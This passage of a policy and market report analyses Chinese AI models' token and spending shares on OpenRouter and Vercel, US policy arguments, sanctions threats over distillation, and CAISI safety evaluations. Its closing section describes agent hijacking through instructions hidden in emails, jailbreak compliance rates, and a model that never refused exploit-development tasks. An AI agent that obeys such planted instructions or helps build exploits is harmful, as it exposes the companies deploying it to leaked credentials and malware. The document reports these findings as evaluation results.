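Anonymous models can make the Chinese total too low as well. Space Bunny Alpha, which some Chinese reports call Space Rabbit, processed nearly 14 trillion tokens within a week of appearing in September. According to *Chinesische Modelle führen bei der weltweiten wöchentlichen KI-Nutzung* (2026), some testers suspected that MiniMax had made it, but neither MiniMax nor OpenRouter had confirmed this. If the testers were right, that week's Chinese count should have been about 76 trillion tokens instead of 62.2 trillion.

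### Who gets the money

A model can lead in tokens and still bring in very little money. At June prices, a trillion tokens would cost roughly $96,000 on V4 Flash and $6.6 million on GPT-5.5, assuming requests of 6,000 input tokens and 400 output tokens, before discounts for text the host has already cached. V4 Flash would need to process 69 times as many tokens as GPT-5.5 to bring in the same revenue.

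OpenRouter acknowledges that V4's share of spending did not rise as much as its token use. Non-Chinese models were clearly ahead across different tasks in OpenRouter's October spending data, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Ranks First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). For example, Claude Opus 5.5 led in classification tasks, such as sorting customer messages by topic, with 10.3% of spending, and DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash was the only Chinese model listed. That same week, Chinese models had 93.5 trillion tokens in the top-nine count and American models had 22.5 trillion.

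The cloud company Vercel publishes fuller spending figures for its AI Gateway, which competes with OpenRouter. Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) covers June, and its *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) covers July.

| Vercel AI Gateway | June tokens | June spending | July tokens | July spending |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
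| Open-weight developers | 29% | Under 4% | 36% | 8.6% |
| Anthropic | 32% | 61% | 30% | 65% |

Vercel's "open-weight" category covers only four Chinese companies (DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai), and only when they serve their own models. It omits Qwen, Xiaomi and Chinese models that run on American hosts, so the true Chinese share was probably higher. Spending is also an estimate, because Vercel values every request at the list price, whatever the customer paid.

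Even so, Vercel's data, like OpenRouter's, show rapid growth in the use of Chinese models. DeepSeek's share of the gateway's tokens rose from less than 1% in April to a quarter in July. But the four Chinese companies together still had well under half, while Chinese models had passed 60% on OpenRouter.

The spending gap narrowed in July. The shares in the table imply that a token sent to Anthropic cost about 14 times as much as one sent to the four Chinese companies in June, and about nine times as much in July. Almost all of the increase in spending on the four companies went to Moonshot and Z.ai, whose newest models cost more than 11 times as much per token as DeepSeek's. Chinese developers can therefore earn more per token when they offer models for harder work. In video generation, Chinese developers already took about 70% of Vercel customers' spending.

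Ramp, a US corporate card provider that tracks its customers' AI purchases, measures how many businesses pay for a type of service. The share of AI-buying businesses that paid for model-serving platforms rose from 4.5% in January to 6.1% in July, Fortune reported. These platforms offer open models from China and elsewhere, so the 6.1% may include businesses that don't use Chinese models. It also leaves out companies that run open models themselves or pay a developer such as DeepSeek directly. Still, it suggests that the heavy use on OpenRouter came from a fairly small part of American business.

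### What cheap tokens replace

Spending understates the use of cheaper models, because a customer who switches to one spends less for the same work. The US start-up Lindy, with just over two dozen employees, had been paying Anthropic more than it spent on payroll. It then moved all its traffic to DeepSeek V4, which Lindy's chief executive called "10x cheaper" in Michigan Public's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* (2026). If two companies each spend $100 on Claude and one moves its work to a Chinese model at a tenth of the price, the Chinese model does half the work but receives only $10 of the $110 total, or 9%.

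Lindy's example does not show that every DeepSeek token replaces a Claude token, because many of the tokens that cheap models process may be for work that nobody would have paid Claude's price to do. The State of AI's *Open Source Is Winning the Token War* describes a post by Jesse Zhang, chief executive of the AI company Decagon, who argues that companies with mature AI systems move to lighter, cheaper models, as Decagon has done. On Vercel, though, Anthropic took more than 80% of July's spending on coding agents while DeepSeek processed nearly a third of the tokens. Many customers were therefore still paying far more for some of the work.

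Cheap models lowered average prices more clearly than they lowered the price of the best models. The average price per token on Vercel fell 13.6% in July, and Vercel attributes the entire fall to customers choosing different models. Some of the savings came from American models, since 85% of OpenAI's added volume went to GPT-5-Nano, its cheapest GPT-5 model. The average price of Anthropic's tokens rose from 3.4 to 4.4 times that of other companies' tokens.

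## How the figures entered US policy and business arguments

In 2025 and early 2026, US government reports measured the spread of Chinese models mainly by downloads and made little use of OpenRouter's counts. By July 2026, when the Trump administration was threatening Chinese developers with sanctions, journalists and investors routinely cited the counts to explain what was at stake.

### CAISI's two measures of adoption

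The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, evaluates AI models. President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directs it to assess how widely foreign models are used as well as what they can do. In September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. According to *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, an announcement by its parent agency, NIST, the DeepSeek models trailed the American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. Yet downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen nearly 1,000% since January.

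CAISI's full report also used OpenRouter data, and counted 97.5 million queries to DeepSeek V3.1 in the four weeks after release (Ticong, 2025, *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*). This was about 25% more than the American open-weight model used for comparison, which implies around 78 million queries for that model. It was probably OpenAI's gpt-oss, the only open-weight model among the four American models. DeepSeek was therefore ahead of its closest American equivalent on OpenRouter, and trailed in adoption only if the comparison included closed models such as GPT-5.

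Download counts ranked the models differently. In December 2025 CAISI measured the adoption of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking by its downloads from Hugging Face in the first month. The model had a tenth as many as DeepSeek R1 at the same point after release and less than a twentieth as many as gpt-oss, so gpt-oss had more than twice R1's early downloads. CAISI's own work contained figures that an official could have cited to show either an American or a Chinese lead in open models.

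### The "Two Loops" paper

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, published the staff paper *Two Loops* in March 2026. The paper argues that wide use of Chinese models helps to improve them (Luong, 2026). In the digital loop, Chinese companies publish their models, developers around the world adapt them, and other Chinese companies build on the results. In the physical loop, Chinese factories and robotics firms deploy small models and collect industrial data to train better ones.

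Luong concludes that US chip controls address only part of the problem. The controls make it harder to train the largest models, but a factory needs far less computing power to adapt a small open model to inspect its products. The Commerce Department has since tightened the controls without changing that approach. On 16 November 2026 it issued a rule to stop Chinese AI firms from using advanced American chips remotely. The chairman of the Select Committee on the CCP praised the rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026).

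The paper's evidence for wide adoption comes from Hugging Face. In late 2025, seven of the ten most downloaded models there were Chinese, and developers had uploaded more than 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family. These figures support the first half of the digital loop. For the second half, in which adoption improves Chinese models, Luong gives examples, such as a ByteDance video-captioning model built on Qwen, but does not estimate the size of the effect. She also reports that American products led in consumer use, with US models receiving 93% of visits to the websites of leading American and Chinese models in August 2025.

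The paper cites OpenRouter only in an endnote, in support of a warning that the Chinese government's token counts are not comparable with data on American token use. Chen went further in her Reuters article on the paper, *China's open-source dominance threatens US AI lead, US advisory body warns*, writing that Chinese models "now dominate worldwide usage rankings" on platforms such as Hugging Face and OpenRouter. For OpenRouter this was premature, since Chinese models had led there only intermittently by March. Chen also attributed the paper's conclusions to the commission, although the paper carries a disclaimer that publication does not imply the commission's endorsement.

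OpenRouter's figures could not test Luong's main argument. The physical loop runs through Chinese factories, which OpenRouter hardly covers, and using a Chinese model on an American server does not necessarily send data to China.

### Where the 80% came from

Luong also repeats what became the most widely quoted number about American use of Chinese models, a rough estimate of 80% that Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm a16z, gave to *The Economist* in August 2025. ciw.news' *US startups adopt Chinese AI models for performance and cost gains* describes his remark and his later clarification. The estimate covered only start-ups that pitched to a16z and used open models. These were 20–30% of applicants, so those using Chinese models were 16–24% of the total.

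| Who gave the figure | Who the 80% refers to |
| --- | --- |
| Casado, August 2025 | Start-ups pitching to a16z that use open models |
| Luong, March 2026 | US start-ups |
| Chen, March 2026 | US AI start-ups |
| Ramaswamy and Perault, April 2026 | Developers building with open-source tools |

Luong and Chen leave out the condition that the start-ups already use open models, which makes the figure three to five times too high. Ramaswamy and Perault (2026) include this condition in *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI*, an essay published by a16z, but they extend the estimate from one investor's applicants to developers in general. They also repeat a common mistake by calling the 30% peak in a16z's study with OpenRouter a share of "all AI usage". Casado's corrected figure is still substantial for a young technology, but it describes companies seeking funding from a16z, and they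 may not resemble other start-ups.

### Kimi K3 and the accusation of copying

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish its weights within days. The model rivalled Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on important benchmarks at a much lower price. MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* reported that the Nasdaq fell 1.4% that Friday in a selloff that K3 intensified but did not start.

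Within a week the White House accused Moonshot of copying Fable through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Developers often distil their own large models to make smaller, cheaper ones. Michael Kratsios, Trump's technology adviser, defended that practice but condemned "large-scale, covert industrial distillation" (Axios, *White House draws new AI line on China*, 2026). This distinction let the administration support open models while threatening Chinese companies that make them.

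Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made the first threat on 21 July. SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026) describes an interview in which he said the government would examine leading Chinese models for stolen technology and could sanction their developers. He also suggested putting pressure on companies that used the models, which he compared to counterfeit goods. Trade Representative Jamieson Greer was less specific, saying the US was taking "a very close look" at how China was spreading its AI, according to OODA Loop's *China's 'AI for All' Offensive Defies US Containment Playbook*. By 23 July Trump had threatened to block American access to Chinese models, DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) reports.

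China's Commerce Ministry replied on 27 July in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026). It said the accusations had no evidence or legal basis and called them a double standard, because American companies had distilled Chinese models too. The ministry also argued that Chinese models followed American ones too quickly for copying to explain their quality. A short interval limits how much a developer could have copied but doesn't rule out copying, because developers can add another model's outputs late in training. Beijing threatened countermeasures, and Semafor's *US could sanction top Chinese AI models* (2026) reported that it was considering limits on foreign access to Chinese models.

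OpenRouter's data can't help settle this dispute, because we can't infer how a developer trained a model from the number of people who use it. Anthropic offered more relevant evidence in October, when it reported industrial-scale attempts to extract Claude's reasoning. Even that would not establish how much of K3's ability came from Claude. Giulia Neaher of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, told DW that much of K3's success was due to Moonshot's talent, infrastructure and resources.

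Bessent had also threatened to put the companies on the Entity List, which restricts what American firms may supply to foreign organisations. Officials had considered this before K3. Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, reported in June that an interagency panel had approved listing DeepSeek, but that the administration had held off to avoid friction with Beijing. According to Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, the administration had still listed no company over distillation by mid-October and was relying on narrower measures such as bans on government purchases.

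The Commerce Department put Z.ai on its Entity List in January 2025, yet the company's GLM models processed 12.2 trillion OpenRouter tokens in one week of November 2026. This suggests that a listing does not cut off American access to a company's models in practice, contrary to what Axios expected. A listing might still scare off cautious customers, but stopping American use of published weights would require a different kind of rule.

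### Should the US back its own open models?

Ramaswamy and Perault expect developers to build much of the world's software on open models, which would give the suppliers of those models influence over technical standards and the values built into AI systems. Chinese companies lead in open models, so Ramaswamy and Perault want the US government to buy open-source tools on equal terms, fund open research and give start-ups affordable computing power. They blame part of China's lead on American politicians, whose talk of licensing and restrictions after ChatGPT's release in 2022 may have discouraged companies from publishing their models.

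Luong also warns of long-term dependence on Chinese models. In *The AI 'death zone' is here*, Minevich (2026) compares their spread to that of Linux on servers and Android on phones, and calls for regular releases of strong American open models, backed by government purchasing.

OpenRouter's history is a good reason to doubt the premise about dependence. Its customers can switch models easily and often do, as Xiaomi's rapid fall down the ranking in late 2026 showed. Developers who have adapted a model to their own data may find it harder to leave, so the argument about dependence is stronger for Qwen's many derivatives than for usage on OpenRouter. Easy switching also means that a good, cheap American model could win customers quickly, as GPT-5.6 Luna did in August. Public funding might help produce more such models, but the token data do not show that the US must act before developers become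 locked in.

### Should it restrict Chinese models?

Supporters of restrictions argue that Chinese models are less secure than American ones, that American companies increasingly rely on them, and that the government should act before the risk grows. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted" when CAISI published its DeepSeek results. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* argues for testing and restricting Chinese models, citing K3's combination of strong coding ability, open weights, low cost and missing guardrails. Bessent saw copying as a separate reason to act, which would apply even to a safe model.

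The main difficulty is enforcement. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, writes that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, so export controls can work only at certain chokepoints. The government could order OpenRouter and American cloud companies to stop serving Chinese models, but it could not delete the copies that people already have. Law-abiding companies would lose a cheap supplier, and the ban would not take away criminals' copies. It would also make OpenRouter's figures misleading, because the Chinese share would collapse even if many customers moved the same models to their own servers.

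Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes testing all models, American and Chinese, for dangers such as help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, and allowing only those that pass onto the market. This would address safety more directly than a rule based on nationality, but both would be hard to apply to copies already in circulation.

Several American AI companies opposed restrictions on open models. On 24 July Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared an open letter supporting open models. Meta, Microsoft and others had signed it, and OpenAI signed later. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that "having more models is a good thing", though he did not explicitly reject a ban. Anthropic did not sign, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote separately that banning open models would be protectionist and ineffective. He wanted limits on chip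 exports, action against distillation and stronger safety tests for every model.

Forlini (2026) points out in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* that the companies all had business reasons for this position. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and OpenAI may have feared that a government able to ban Chinese models would also control its own releases. Those motives make the companies' appeals to principle less convincing, but they do not weaken the point about enforcement, which Amodei made even though Chinese models compete with his company's.

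### Do limits on American models help Chinese ones?

Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs the model-testing company Arena, said in Chan and O'Brien (2026), *Meet the American techies*, that "restricting an American model can immediately create an opening for a Chinese competitor." His argument assumes that customers who lose a model will look for a replacement and that a Chinese one will often suit them best. In a recent example, the Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to force Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market for more than two weeks, and Z.ai released GLM-5.2 four days later.

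The June controls came too late to be the main cause of the rise of Chinese models. US companies had been sending over 30% of their OpenRouter tokens to these models since February, and the models had taken the lead across the platform by early June.

The controls could still have added to the rise. The Chinese share of US companies' tokens was higher in July than at any time in the spring, and reached roughly 60% late in the month, weeks after Anthropic's models had returned. If customers had wanted only a temporary substitute, the share should have dropped when they got Fable back, so perhaps some had lost confidence in American supply. But GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 came out during the same weeks and would have attracted customers anyway. Fable's users could also have turned to Anthropic's other models or to OpenAI's, which were closer substitutes than a cheap Chinese model.

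OpenRouter could test the argument by comparing the later choices of accounts that used Fable before 12 June with those of similar accounts that had never used it. Without that comparison, Angelopoulos's warning is a reasonable prediction about future restrictions but a weak explanation of what happened in 2026.

### Do cheap Chinese models threaten American revenue?

Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* begins its case with OpenRouter's weekly ranking from July, in which Chinese models held the top five places. It argues that most office work does not need the best model, so companies will give routine tasks to cheap open models and pay American laboratories only for the hardest ones. That would hurt OpenAI and Anthropic, whose valuations assume that advanced AI will stay scarce and expensive. An investor told Axios that open models might eventually handle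 95% of companies' queries, leaving 5% for the two laboratories. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's technology chief, described the laboratories as "clearly terrified".

Even if the investor is right, American laboratories could take most of the money. Krikorian says cheap models can cost up to 50 times less. At that ratio, if 95 queries cost $1 each on open models and five cost $50 each on American ones, the American laboratories would receive $250 of the $345 total, or 72%. Spending on OpenRouter already shows a similar pattern. Minevich cites an analysis that gives Anthropic about 12% of tokens but roughly half of spending. Those shares imply that customers pay about seven times as much for an Anthropic token as for the average token from other providers.

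Even with a large share of spending, the laboratories could be losing revenue to cheaper models. If all 100 queries had gone to the expensive models, the laboratories would have earned $5,000 instead of $250. The actual loss would be smaller by an unknown amount, because many of the 95 cheap queries would never have been made at $50 each. The threat to revenue therefore depends on how much existing work customers move to cheaper models and how quickly demand for difficult work grows, and a ranking by tokens measures neither.

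### Adoption and safety

How much a model's spread matters for safety depends on the weakness. Some weaknesses harm the model's users. In agent hijacking, for example, an attacker hides instructions in an email, and a company's AI agent follows them and may leak passwords or install malware. The expected damage grows as more companies give agents access to their systems. Other weaknesses help users harm someone else. One criminal who gets help with a cyberattack can do great damage, even if hardly anyone else uses the model.

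CAISI's 2025 tests found that agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model at the time were 12 times more likely than those based on leading American models to follow malicious instructions. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, a way of wording requests to get around a model's refusals, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

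CAISI's 2026 results were more mixed. In May, it estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models but cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. In 2025, it had found that a comparable American model was 35% cheaper than DeepSeek's best, so the new result weakened one of the official arguments against using DeepSeek. The V4 evaluation included no safeguard tests.

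CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) did include them, and found clear progress:

| Test | Result for GLM-5.2 |
| --- | --- |
| Publicly known hijacking attacks | None succeeded |
| Hijacking attacks tailored to the model | Resisted longer than other open models, but less well than closed American ones |
| Openly malicious cyber requests | Refused most, even with the best of 30 public jailbreaks |
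| Ten tasks to develop software exploits | Never refused |
| Sensitive biology questions | Answered more than American models did, but fewer than other Chinese models did |

The results for cyber requests suggest that GLM-5.2 reacts more to stated bad intentions than to dangerous work. Its weaker ability partly offsets this. On an exploit development benchmark, it scored a little over half as high as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which CAISI tested with some safeguards switched off.

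The refusals also offer little protection against a determined user, because anyone who runs an open-weight model privately can alter it to remove them. CAISI therefore treats its results as a lower limit on how easily people could misuse the model. Users can alter American open models in the same way. Amodei thinks broad access to powerful models is at least as likely to help attackers as defenders, which is also an objection to subsidising American open models.

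Token share is therefore a poor measure of either danger. Someone who wants to misuse a model has good reason to run it privately, where OpenRouter records nothing. Meinhardt and colleagues note that no central source provides complete data on how open models spread. A harmful request may also use far fewer tokens than a harmless coding job.

The total share of Chinese models doesn't show the differences that matter most for hijacking risk. If a company replaced an old DeepSeek model with GLM-5.2, it would become harder to attack, but the Chinese share would stay the same. The host matters too, because it can add its own filters. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and warns that the results might differ on Z.ai's service or another company's. An agent's access also matters more than its token volume, since an agent with access to a payroll system could cause serious harm with a few thousand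 tokens, while one that summarises public news could process a trillion with little to steal. A useful estimate of the risk would count the companies whose agents can read private data or act on their own, and record which model each company uses and who hosts it.
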